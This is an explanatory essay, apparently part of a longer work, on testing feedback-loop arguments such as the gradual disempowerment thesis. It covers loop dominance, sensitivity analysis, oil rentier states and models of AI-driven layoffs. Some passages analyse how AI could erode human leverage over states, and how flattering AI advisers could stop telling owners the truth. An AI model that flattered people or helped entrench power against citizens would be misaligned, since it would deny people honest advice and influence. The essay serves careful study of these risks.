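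Climate scientists have argued over this limit. Roe and a colleague applied the formula to a bell-shaped distribution of plausible gains, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The resulting amplifications are lopsided, with a long tail of high values. A gain one standard deviation below the mean gives an amplification of 2.1, the mean gives 2.9, and one standard deviation above gives 4.5. The researchers concluded that very strong warming would remain hard to rule out.

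Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, reply that the formula produces the extreme values because it ignores how the gain changes with temperature. When they include this change, the response stays finite as the gain approaches one. Their simple climate model has two stable states, the present climate and an Earth frozen over, with a threshold about 10 degrees below today's average temperature. In this model, a small disturbance has a large effect only at or near a tipping point, where a stable state disappears.

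The objection is mathematically sound, and the bus model behaves the same way. Lowering b from 1.2 to 1 moves the good state only from 0.05 to 0.07, but lowering it from 0.88 to 0.86 moves the final loss from 0.10 to 0.98. A small change can still have a large effect if the system is near a tipping point, so anyone who predicts a collapse from a small cause has to estimate how near the system is.

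### Delay in the balancing response

A balancing response can come too late, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Suppose the council in the bus model doesn't notice a problem until month 24, when 16 percent of the service is gone, and then needs six months to restore the money. By month 30 the loss is 28 percent, just over the threshold, and the effort that would have worked in month 24 is no longer enough.

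Delay can also make a balancing loop overshoot. Suppose the bus company has been 100 drivers short for some time, and each month it hires enough drivers to remove half the shortfall in its latest figures. If the figures are current, the shortfall falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. If they are two months old, the shortage is gone after two months, but the company keeps hiring because its figures still show one. It ends up with 75 drivers too many, lays people off and is later 56 short, and the swings slowly shrink. If the figures are three months old, it ends up with 125 too many and later 150 too few, and the swings keep growing.

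Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, find a similar effect in a well-known model of a firm that hires and fires to keep its stock of goods steady. The model has only balancing loops, but a single rise in demand makes employment and stock oscillate. The oscillations are more pronounced and last longer when the firm takes longer to hire or fire. A steep fall may therefore be half of an oscillation rather than a slide toward a new steady state. An analyst needs data covering at least one full oscillation to tell the two apart.

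### Thomas's rule

Some claims can be rejected without any numbers. A system with more than one steady state must contain a reinforcing loop, so a claim that society has several possible steady states is wrong if the system it describes has no such loop. The biologist René Thomas conjectured this rule in 1981 while studying how cells with the same genes settle into different types. *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (Soulé, 2003) gave a general proof, using a theorem that economists had used to study whether the prices of goods uniquely determine wages and other costs.

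If someone claims that a town could settle at either a good or a bad level of bus service under the same conditions, but every loop in their account is balancing, then either they have missed a reinforcing loop or the town has only one steady state. According to the proof, the loop has to be reinforcing only somewhere in the range of possible values.

The rule has exceptions that matter for social data. Soulé proves it for quantities that are not at the edge of their range. He also gives an example that has two steady states but no reinforcing loop, using two quantities that cannot fall below zero. Shares of a population have edges too, at 0 and 100 percent. Soulé shows that the rule still holds at the edges if each quantity also decays by itself, as x does in the bus model because of the restoring term.

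*Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) stresses that the rule does not tell us when a reinforcing loop is sufficient for two stable states. The bus model with b at 1.2 has the loop but only one steady state. Finding a reinforcing loop therefore shows only that two stable states are possible. Showing that they exist also requires the magnitudes of the effects involved.

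### What a loop diagram leaves out

A loop diagram draws the signed links as arrows without magnitudes, so it looks the same whether b is 1.2, 1 or 0.85, even though the bus service is safe at one of these values and disappears at another. The diagram also can't show whether the gain exceeds one, where a threshold lies or how long the process takes. The signed chains for the gradual disempowerment thesis have the same limits.

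System dynamics, the branch of systems analysis that simulates feedback on computers, therefore adds a second kind of diagram. This diagram tracks stocks (such as the number of buses) and flows (buses added or withdrawn each month), with an equation for each arrow. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) illustrates the difference using loans. In one balancing loop, borrowers who default get worse credit scores, so they receive fewer loans and have fewer chances to default again. The loop diagram doesn't show how long it takes for repaying a loan to improve a borrower's score, and that delay substantially changes how the lending system behaves.

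Listing more loops does little to show whether a reinforcing loop wins. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) counts 43,722,744 feedback loops in Urban Dynamics, a computer model of a city. With that many, a critic and a defender of any forecast could each pick a hundred that support their view.

### Ranking the loops

Loop dominance analysis tries to find which loops in a model produce its behaviour at each moment. One family of methods uses eigenvalues to calculate how sensitive the system's basic patterns of growth, decay and oscillation are to each loop's gain. Another traces the causal paths between variables. Loops that Matter, a method introduced by Schoenberg and colleagues, belongs to the second family and needs little more than arithmetic.

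The method first gives each link a score, which is the share of the change in an effect that comes from one of its causes. For example, suppose z equals 2x + y. When x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, z rises from 14 to 19. The change in x alone would have raised z by 4, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives the loop's score. Dividing that score by the sum of the absolute values of the scores of all connected loops gives the loop's share. A loop or set of loops dominates if it accounts for at least half of the change.

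They test the method on the spread of a new product among a million people, beginning with one buyer. Buyers persuade others to buy, which is a reinforcing loop, but each sale leaves fewer people to persuade, which is a balancing loop. The reinforcing loop dominates for about nine and a half years, until half of the people have bought the product and annual sales peak. After that, the balancing loop dominates and growth slows. Someone who measured the loops in year five would have found the reinforcing loop clearly dominant, but would have been wrong to assume that growth would keep accelerating.

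In another of their models, yeast cells multiply in a closed vessel and produce alcohol that eventually kills them. The reinforcing loop of cell growth dominates for the first half of the run. Three balancing loops then dominate in turn: alcohol slows births, then alcohol kills cells, and finally natural deaths eliminate the remaining cells. The method helps explain a run after a computer has produced it. To forecast with it, an analyst has to run the model forward and check whether a different loop becomes dominant.

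The method also cannot show which loops hold a society in a steady state unless the analyst first disturbs the model, because nothing changes at a steady state and every loop scores zero. It measures only changes that loops produce, so it misleads when an outside force causes most of the change. For example, if bus ridership is falling because car prices are falling, the highest-scoring loop may have little to do with the decline. Because the scores are calculated from a model, they are also only as good as its equations.

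### Varying every uncertain number

For a real town, nobody knows b, the outside push or the present loss to two decimal places, and a single run of the model doesn't show this uncertainty. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst chooses a plausible range for each uncertain number, draws many combinations from those ranges, runs the model for each combination, and reports the share of runs that end in the bad state.

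Suppose the evidence puts b anywhere between 0.8 and 1.3, with every value equally plausible, and the loss now stands at 7 percent. The bad state follows for the 14 percent of values below 0.87. For another 47 percent, both states exist, but the service stays at the good one unless something pushes it past the threshold. For the remaining 39 percent, the bad state doesn't exist. Reporting only that the model "can produce collapse" would be accurate but would omit how likely each case is.

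The other numbers should vary too. If the outside push can lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the share of combinations that end badly rises from 14 to 16 percent. If the push is known to be 0.05 but the present loss could be anywhere from nothing to half the service, the share is 38 percent. So the council would do better to find out how much of its service it has already lost than to study car prices. In a larger model, a researcher can also record which loop dominates in each run, as Schoenberg and colleagues propose, to check whether the explanation holds across runs as well as the result.

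When one number is almost unknown, it can be more informative to calculate the value at which the answer changes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect since the launch of coding agents at 9 percent, and the effect appears to be rising. They stress that both the data and the model are uncertain, but a reader who doubts the 9 percent estimate can still compare a different one with the 15 percent threshold.

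These shares depend on the assumed ranges. If the council had assumed that b lay between 0.8 and 1, the share of bad outcomes in the same model would have been 35 percent instead of 14. Anyone who reports such a share should give the evidence for each range, and should call the share a probability only if the ranges reflect how likely each value is.

The form of the equation is also uncertain, and varying the parameter values doesn't test it. If the reinforcing term in the bus model were x/(0.5 + x) instead of x²/(0.25 + x²), it would still equal 0.5 when half the service had gone. But early losses would matter more, the threshold would vanish, and with b at 1 the service would always settle at a loss of 59 percent. Published models of AI depend on similar choices. For instance, *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) gets a threshold by assuming that skill is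 harder to rebuild the less of it remains. A sensitivity analysis should include at least one plausible alternative form and report its results separately.

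## Finding the counteracting forces and testing whether they last

In the bus model, the council's effort to restore buses (b) stayed the same no matter how many had been lost. A real council's effort is less steady, since councillors pay for buses partly because passengers vote, and fewer voters use the service as it shrinks.

This can change the outcome. With b fixed at 1.2, the service recovers from any loss. Suppose instead that half of this effort comes from passenger pressure, which shrinks in proportion to the buses lost. Then b is 1.2 with a full timetable, 0.9 when half the buses have gone and 0.6 when all of them have. The service now recovers only from losses below 28 percent, and larger losses lead to the loss of every bus. If only a tenth of the effort depends on passengers, the service still recovers from any loss. A threshold appears once that share exceeds about a sixth.

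An analyst who finds a force that opposes the drift today also has to ask how much of that force will remain once the drift has progressed.

### Where to look

Most counteracting forces in a society belong to one of six kinds.

- Prices and costs. As more commuters drive, the roads fill up and driving gets slower. But if the buses sit in the same traffic, they get slower too, and the force may not help them at all.
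- Saturation. Passengers who can't drive stay on the buses however bad the timetable gets. Every decline runs out of things to take eventually, though perhaps only at a level nobody wants.
- Entry and exit. A minibus firm may take over an abandoned route. Residents may also move to a town with better buses, which helps them but removes the people most likely to complain.
- Law and taxation. The council can charge for parking and spend the money on buses.
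- Voters and protest. Passengers can vote the council out, or march on the town hall.
- Imitation of those who do well. If the next town keeps its buses and its shops prosper, the council may copy it.

The analyst then checks whether each force acts on the quantity that is drifting. Free taxis for pensioners would reduce the harm from lost buses but wouldn't bring any buses back. Similarly, a basic income paid from taxes on AI profits could keep people fed and housed, but it might do nothing to restore their influence over the government, if that is the quantity that is drifting.

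The best evidence of a counteracting force's strength is its past behaviour, such as how many buses the council restored the last time numbers fell. The force also has to act before the drift reaches the threshold. When the council cut its effort in the bus model, the loss took about 29 months to reach the threshold, so an election due in month 48 would have come too late.

One way to test dependence is to imagine that the drift has gone halfway and ask whether the force would still work. Some forces grow as the drift proceeds. The council earns more from parking as more people drive, and a tax on AI profits would raise more as AI took over more of the work. Other forces weaken, such as the voting power of passengers, which falls as their number does.

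### The dependence argument

The central worry in the gradual disempowerment thesis is that people's main restraints on states and firms are the kind that shrink. States need people to pay taxes, as well as to do the work and fighting that Duvenaud described. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Those people can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

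Firms depend on people in much the same way. Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Strikes and boycotts give workers and customers leverage because firms need both groups.

Now suppose machines do the work. Tax revenue comes from AI profits, so the state loses little if its schools decline. Surveillance and weapons are automated, so the state can use them without soldiers' consent. A strike costs an employer almost nothing if machines could do the strikers' work the next day. Citizens may still have all their legal rights, but the government now faces few consequences for ignoring them.

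The argument is strong because one cause weakens many restraints together. If elections, courts, unions and soldiers' consciences all work mainly because the state needs people, they could fail at about the same time, even though someone might list them as four separate safeguards.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check, but they argue that influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Using one of the three to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. If wages collapse and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people lose the leverage they had as taxpayers and depend on the state for their income.

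This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. States may also treat citizens well because officials believe they should, because courts and constitutions create habits that are hard to break, or because powerful people compete for popular support. Kulveit and colleagues attribute most of the fit between what states do and their citizens' interests to human involvement, but they don't measure that share. If states' need for their citizens accounted for only a tenth of the restraint, losing it might be bearable, as it was for the council, but it might not be if that need accounted for half.

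### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals*, an April 2025 essay by Raymond D. and Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a more general version of this pattern. It defines a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a continuing threat weakens someone's capacity to respond to it. Its opening example is a city that organised crime gradually takes over. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and gain a reputation that silences opposition, and each success makes the next one easier.

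The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together). Most counteracting forces need all three, so the division is useful for testing them. Bus passengers could keep their votes but lose their influence if the only newspaper covering the council closed. Citizens could likewise keep the vote but lose track of what their government was doing if they came to rely on AI systems that explained it badly.

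Raymond D. and Cotton-Barratt add that the point of no return usually comes well before the end. A country at war may lose the factories it needs to make weapons while its army is still in the field. So a counteracting force may still exist but already be too weak to win.

They think that most existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, would involve such a spiral, but admit that they have no "tight argument" for this. Most of their examples are also cases where the response failed. HIV destroys the immune system that should fight it, but the body clears most other infections. Gangs have taken over some cities but been defeated in others. We can learn from the failures that such spirals can run to the end, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

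HIV also shows that a lasting counteracting force can come from outside the failing system. Drugs that suppress the virus work even in a patient whose immune system is badly damaged. Similarly, a city can bring in national police whom the local gang hasn't bribed. But if every country drifted toward a bad steady state at once, nobody outside could help.

### Davidson's four forces

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that several counteracting forces would survive the loss of human work. He relies mainly on ownership, demand for culture, formal power and advice from aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue what people want.

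He adds that the people who own the machines could have capable AI invest the income for them, as a fund manager does today. If AI systems earned their own wages, competition would push those wages down toward the cost of the computers they run on, because anyone could copy such workers. The AI systems would then have little to save, and a state could tax what remained at more than 50 percent.

Kulveit, who co-wrote the original paper, replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But a reader writing on Kulveit's behalf argued that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner whose pension is stolen may starve. This seems right. People who lost their property would no longer have wages to fall back on, and anyone who owns nothing would have neither property nor wages.

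The same reader observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another commenter objected that the law excludes AI systems at least as strictly. Rules that exclude both would concentrate wealth among a few people without transferring it to machines. So ownership is a good answer to the claim that all people would lose their economic power, but not to the claim that most would.

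The cultural objection is that people with money would still decide what sells. People who chose material that was bad for them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished. One reply in the paper's defense is that culture largely creates buyers' preferences. For example, anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence what some of the richest social media users believe.

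The French court read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because few writers on its own side were as witty. One commenter drew a more hopeful lesson from this. Once AI could easily produce witty material, groups that wanted people to stay in charge might need only 1 percent of the AI-made material to match the appeal of the other 99 percent. The argument holds only if extra effort soon stops making material more engaging, and nobody yet knows whether it does.

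Davidson's third force is formal power. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control of systems that obey them. There are only a few dozen such people, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation. One of the paper's authors replies with the British monarchy as a counterexample. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, as its predecessors did in the Middle Ages, but the King no longer decides how to spend it.

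The example of the English monarchy supports the thesis less than it first appears to. As another reader pointed out, English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. Rulers can keep formal power after losing real power, but in this case people took power from the kings by force or threatened to, which is closer to an open struggle than to a gradual decline.

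A better reply is that rulers may accept a bad bargain. One of the paper's authors imagines a leader who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, since those who refuse may lose power before they can benefit. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

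Finally, aligned AI advisers could warn people of what was coming. One objection is that leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. Another is that it matters whom the AI serves. If a government's AI serves the institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, and if it serves the president personally, he gains the powers of a dictator. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee the first problem and change the AI's goals. His own attempt to defend the thesis suggests one reason. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies find that candid systems make them look bad, and eventually even the companies' owners have no adviser who will tell them the truth. He found this version of the thesis more convincing than he had expected, though still not likely.

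These four forces are less independent than they look. Demand for culture depends on people having money, which depends on a state that enforces property. The state answers to the people who formally run it only if its machines obey them. Apart from advice, each force therefore rests on AI that does what its owners or rulers want, and advice rests on AI that tells them the truth. If that condition holds, Davidson is probably right that some people would stay in control. He guesses that all people losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But most people own little and hold no office, so they would depend on how those few treated them. (He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, which is a question about when to act.)

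### Conflict and mobilisation

Jedlička objects that feedback in the scenarios of Kulveit and of Kasirzadeh is "exclusively" reinforcing.

This is not accurate for Kulveit's paper. Kulveit and colleagues do consider balancing feedback, but expect most of it to fail. They describe protest and revolution as checks on the state, and argue that AI would weaken these checks by helping governments predict and shut down unrest. They also discuss whether social systems could correct one another, and propose remedies including regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against handing too much over to AI. Jedlička himself acknowledges that they mention revolution and expect automated security to prevent it.

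A narrower version of his objection does hold. The paper mainly covers protest in a world where machines already do the policing, with little on the years before that. During those years, many people might already have lost their work while the police and soldiers were still human. Protest could then be at its strongest, because people would have both a grievance and time, and the government would still need other people to suppress them. Whether the thesis holds through this period depends on whether people lose their work before machines replace the police and soldiers.

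Jedlička cites both historical and present-day evidence that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, though he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. His present-day cases include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and strikes in creative industries for rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than weavers were.

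The best reply comes from the dependence argument. Screenwriters can win rules on AI by striking because studios still need their scripts, so their success shows only that the restraint works now. Rules won before that bargaining power fades could outlast it, as long as someone keeps enforcing them.

Mobilisation can also strengthen the reinforcing forces. Jedlička expects that people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc that defends the industry, and that some users will grow attached to AI companions and speak up for them. He adds that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. An analyst should therefore not assume that protest will counteract the reinforcing forces, and should find out who is likely to organise and for what.

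His point about differences between countries is more useful for testing the thesis, which predicts that people will lose influence worldwide. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and protect workers to different degrees. If some countries kept people in charge and did well, others could copy them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that limit AI will instead fall behind, and that the strongest economies will be those whose people have the least influence. Data on how well countries do with stricter or looser limits on AI could eventually show which prediction is right.

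### States that live on oil

Oil offers a rough test of the dependence argument, because some governments already get most of their money without needing their citizens to earn it. Political scientists call these rentier states. In a common definition, foreigners pay the state directly, and few people take part in producing the revenue. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other countries.

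If states respect citizens partly because they need their taxes, governments funded by oil should be less democratic than others with similar incomes. Specialists on the Middle East had long believed this, but almost every government in the region was authoritarian, so they had few democracies there for comparison. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for other influences, such as Islam.

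He found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not. This fits the dependence argument well, because mines and oil wells employ few people and the state can capture much of the profit, whereas farming needs many workers and its earnings mostly stay in private hands.

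Ross tested whether oil lets governments buy off their citizens with low taxes and patronage, lets them pay for stronger security forces, or lets countries grow rich without the social changes that usually accompany democracy. He found at least limited support for each explanation. Only the evidence on low taxes bears directly on the claim about taxpayers, so the overall association overstates the support for that claim. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a political scientist who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but saw little sign that taxation there had ever led people to demand democracy.

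Comparisons between countries can also mislead because weak institutions may keep a country both from becoming democratic and from developing any industry except oil, which would make oil look like the cause of the dictatorship. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data that go back as far as 1800, to see whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. They found no such tendency, and many of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

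Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments in developing countries gained control of it during the 1970s. This fits the dependence argument, since oil money can free a state from relying on taxpayers only if the state receives it. However, they proposed treating the two periods separately after Haber and Menaldo had published, so their finding is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

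The effect is not universal either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman (2010) argues that the fear that oil condemns Russia to authoritarian rule is exaggerated.

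The evidence after 1980 mainly concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies. The gradual disempowerment thesis depends on a different claim, that established democracies would stop serving their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, even though its fuel exports were 13.46 percent of national output in 1995 by Ross's figures, compared with 11.95 percent for Iran in 1983. One country proves little, but Norway shows that rights can survive a large flow of money that citizens did not earn.

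In another way, oil is too mild a test. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so even a very rich ruler has to keep many people loyal. AI could remove that need as well, and no oil state shows what would happen then.

Another difference is that oil revenue often goes straight to the state, whereas AI profits would go to private firms first. A government that taxed those firms would still depend on their owners, who might use that dependence to demand a say. This could protect owners from the state without helping anyone else. The oil evidence therefore gives moderate support to the claim that governments that don't need taxpayers find it easier to refuse them power, but much less support to the claim that citizens would lose power they already have.

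### A worked example

The table applies the four questions to citizens' influence over the government of an established democracy during the decades when AI takes over most paid work. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and readers can change any they disagree with and see what follows. If new kinds of work appeared quickly enough, several ratings would improve because the state and firms would still need people.

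Strikes work fastest, but they depend almost entirely on employers needing people's work, so they are most powerful at the start. Elections matter more in the long run because a vote does not depend on having a job, though its effect depends on whether officials, soldiers and machines obey the result. The rating for elections is therefore the one most worth checking, and an analyst would learn more about it from the automation of police and armies than from the unemployment rate.

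| Force | Strength | Speed | Dependence on the state or firms needing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: falling wages make people cheaper to hire | Weak, because a job at a very low wage gives little influence | Months to years | High |
| Saturation: some jobs stay with people by law or preference | Weak to moderate, depending on which jobs | Acts only late in the process | Partial, since laws can change and customers need money |
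| Exit: people move to countries that treat them better | Weak, if those countries do not need them either | Years | High |
| Taxes on AI profits, paid out to everyone | Strong for income, uncertain for influence | One to five years | Partial: revenue grows with AI, but governments must choose to share it |
| Elections | Strong while officials and security forces obey the result | Up to about five years | Partial, and higher once machines do the policing |
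| Strikes | Strong now in some industries | Days to months | Almost total |
| Mass protest | Moderate, and strong if police refuse orders | Weeks to years | High once machines do the policing |
| Imitation of countries that keep people in charge | Moderate if those countries prosper, harmful if they fall behind | A decade or more | Partial |

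## Checking a published model of AI layoffs and consumer demand

The argument that layoffs reduce spending, and that falling sales then lead firms to automate further, became financial news in February 2026. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, after an imagined crisis. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The firm calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that it may have helped cause that week's fall in share prices.

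In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and buy AI to protect their profits. CitriniResearch calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". By "negative" it means harmful. Engineers use "negative feedback" for a balancing loop, but this one is reinforcing, since two of its four links are negative:

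AI use → (−) wages paid → (+) consumer spending → (+) profits → (−) AI use

The scenario gives no figure for the strength of the last link, which closes the loop. A company with falling sales has a reason to cut costs, but it also has less work to automate and less money to invest. CitriniResearch addresses the lack of money with the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so a company can spend more on AI even when sales are weak.

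That is a good answer, but the example doesn't fit the memo's claim that every dollar saved on staff went into AI. The company saved $30 million on staff and spent only half of it on AI, which became income for the AI suppliers. The other half went to its owners or customers. How far demand falls depends on what the suppliers, owners and customers do with the money.

AI keeps improving throughout the model's scenario, which could cause layoffs even if sales didn't fall. Falling sales are driving the spiral only if layoffs would continue after AI stopped improving.

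### The reply from Citadel Securities

The market-maker Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply within days. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities used economic data to "prove" that the scenario rests on a misunderstanding. CitriniResearch writes for investors and describes itself as bullish on AI, while Citadel Securities trades securities and addressed its reply to institutional clients. Both firms' interests in financial markets are a reason to check each step, though they don't make any step wrong.

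The reply cites labour-market data from early 2026, which show only that mass displacement had not yet begun. Its more general arguments are about four counteracting forces.

The first balancing loop involves the price of compute, the processing capacity that AI runs on. If companies automate quickly, demand for compute rises and so does its price. When AI becomes more expensive than a worker, the company keeps the worker. This loop is real, but new data centres and more efficient software weaken it over time. It also protects jobs better than it protects wages. If AI can do a job for $20 an hour, a person can keep that job by accepting less than $20.

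Lower prices are another force, since they let people who keep their incomes buy more. A laid-off product manager in the scenario goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as a driver. Prices would have to fall by three-quarters to restore her purchasing power, and her mortgage payments wouldn't fall at all. The effect on total spending therefore depends on how many people lose their jobs.

Citadel Securities also cites an accounting identity. Everything an economy produces is counted as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise, so output cannot keep growing while total demand collapses. This argument is correct, and it is a problem for "ghost GDP", the scenario's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

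The identity doesn't rule out a fall in consumption, because investment could rise to offset it. In the scenario, consumer spending is 70 percent of the economy, so a 10 percent fall would leave a gap of 7 percent of GDP. Citadel Securities puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, so it would have to reach 9 percent to fill the gap by itself. The largest technology companies in the scenario spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year, which is far too little. A deep fall in consumption would therefore probably reduce measured output too, unless other investment, exports or government spending made up the difference. The result would look like an ordinary recession, which the identity allows.

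The reply is right that owners spend or invest some of their profits. But a company has little reason to build a new factory or shop if its customers are losing their incomes, so investment may be weakest when it would help the economy most. The last force is a fiscal response, meaning governments would tax, spend or regulate to offset the damage. That is a prediction about politics, and how much the response would help depends on how quickly it comes and how much influence citizens still have.

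Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, negligible investment and unlimited compute. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because offsetting forces such as fiscal policy and investment could each be only somewhat weak and together still fail to make up for a large loss of wages. Whether they would fail depends on their size relative to the lost wages, and neither the scenario nor the reply includes that calculation.

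### How The AI Layoff Trap works

A week after the scenario appeared, two university researchers asked why companies that could see the danger would not stop automating. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) answer with a model in which every firm foresees the effect on demand but still automates too much.

Several firms make the same product. Each has L tasks, and every task yields one unit of the product whether a person or AI performs it. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to hand to AI than the last. A firm that automates a share α of its tasks therefore has costs of

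C = L(w − sα) + (k/2)Lα²

where k is the difficulty of fitting AI into the firm's work.

People who lose their jobs recover a share η of their wages from new work, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the product, so each automated task removes spending of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

With N firms and an average automation rate of ᾱ, total spending on the product is

D = A + λwLN − ℓLNᾱ

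Here A is spending by other buyers, which stays fixed. In the basic version, the firms' owners buy none of the product.

The firms sell everything they make at whatever price buyers will pay, and each receives an equal share of the spending, D/N. This creates the externality. When one firm automates a task, total spending falls by ℓ, but the firm's own revenue falls by only ℓ/N. Its rivals lose the rest. The firm stops automating when the saving on the next task no longer covers its own lost revenue and the cost of integration:

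s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Both formulas hold as long as they give a rate between 0 and 1. The difference between them, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the amount of over-automation. Neither formula contains the other firms' choices, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does best to automate at the competitive rate whatever it expects its rivals to do, even if they promise to automate less.

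### A worked example

Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3. Workers spend half their income on the product, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their wages. There are ten firms, and k is 1. Then s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35 and ℓ/N = 0.035. Competing firms automate 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5 percent of their tasks. Their joint profit would be highest if they automated 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 percent.

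When all firms automate at the same rate, each firm gains (s − ℓ)α − (k/2)α² per task compared with no automation anywhere. The table is also based on the assumption that other buyers spend 0.5 per task, just enough for the firms to break even before AI arrives.

| | No automation | Best for joint profit | Competition | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 66.5% | 100% |
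| Owners' gain per task | 0 | 0.061 | 0.012 | −0.15 |
| Workers' income per task | 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Total spending per task | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Competition eliminates about four-fifths of the owners' potential gain, but they still end up slightly better off than without AI. The workers lose almost half their income. A few competitors are enough to cause most of the over-automation, since two firms would automate 52.5 percent of their tasks and an unlimited number would automate 70 percent.

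Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when integration costs nothing. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that AI save a firm less than the spending it destroys (s < ℓ). If AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3, it saves only 0.2, and the gains per task are as follows.

| | The other nine firms hold back | The other nine firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm holds back | 0 | −0.315 |
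| This firm automates | 0.165 | −0.15 |

Automating is better for each firm in both columns, yet all ten firms end up worse off than if none had automated. With AI at its original cost of 0.3 and no integration cost, the dilemma disappears because the firms automate everything and this also maximises their joint profit. In this respect, cheaper AI makes the trap less severe for owners, though not for workers.

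Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals, which is 0.315 here. In the model, this tax brings automation down to 35 percent. A universal basic income adds to A, which is not in the formula for α, so it leaves automation unchanged. A profit tax takes the same share of a firm's profit at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable. Even giving workers all their firms' profits would lower automation only from 66.5 to 63.6 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that "only" the automation tax works, but they judge each policy solely by whether it removes this externality. A basic income could still do more for people who lose their jobs.

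### A trap without a spiral

Each firm in the model chooses once, at the same time as the others, and then the game ends. Their automation reduces demand, but the drop in demand does not lead any firm to automate more. If other buyers halved their spending, the firms would earn less but automate as much as before, because A is not in the formula. The model therefore lacks the link that closes CitriniResearch's loop and has a loop gain of zero.

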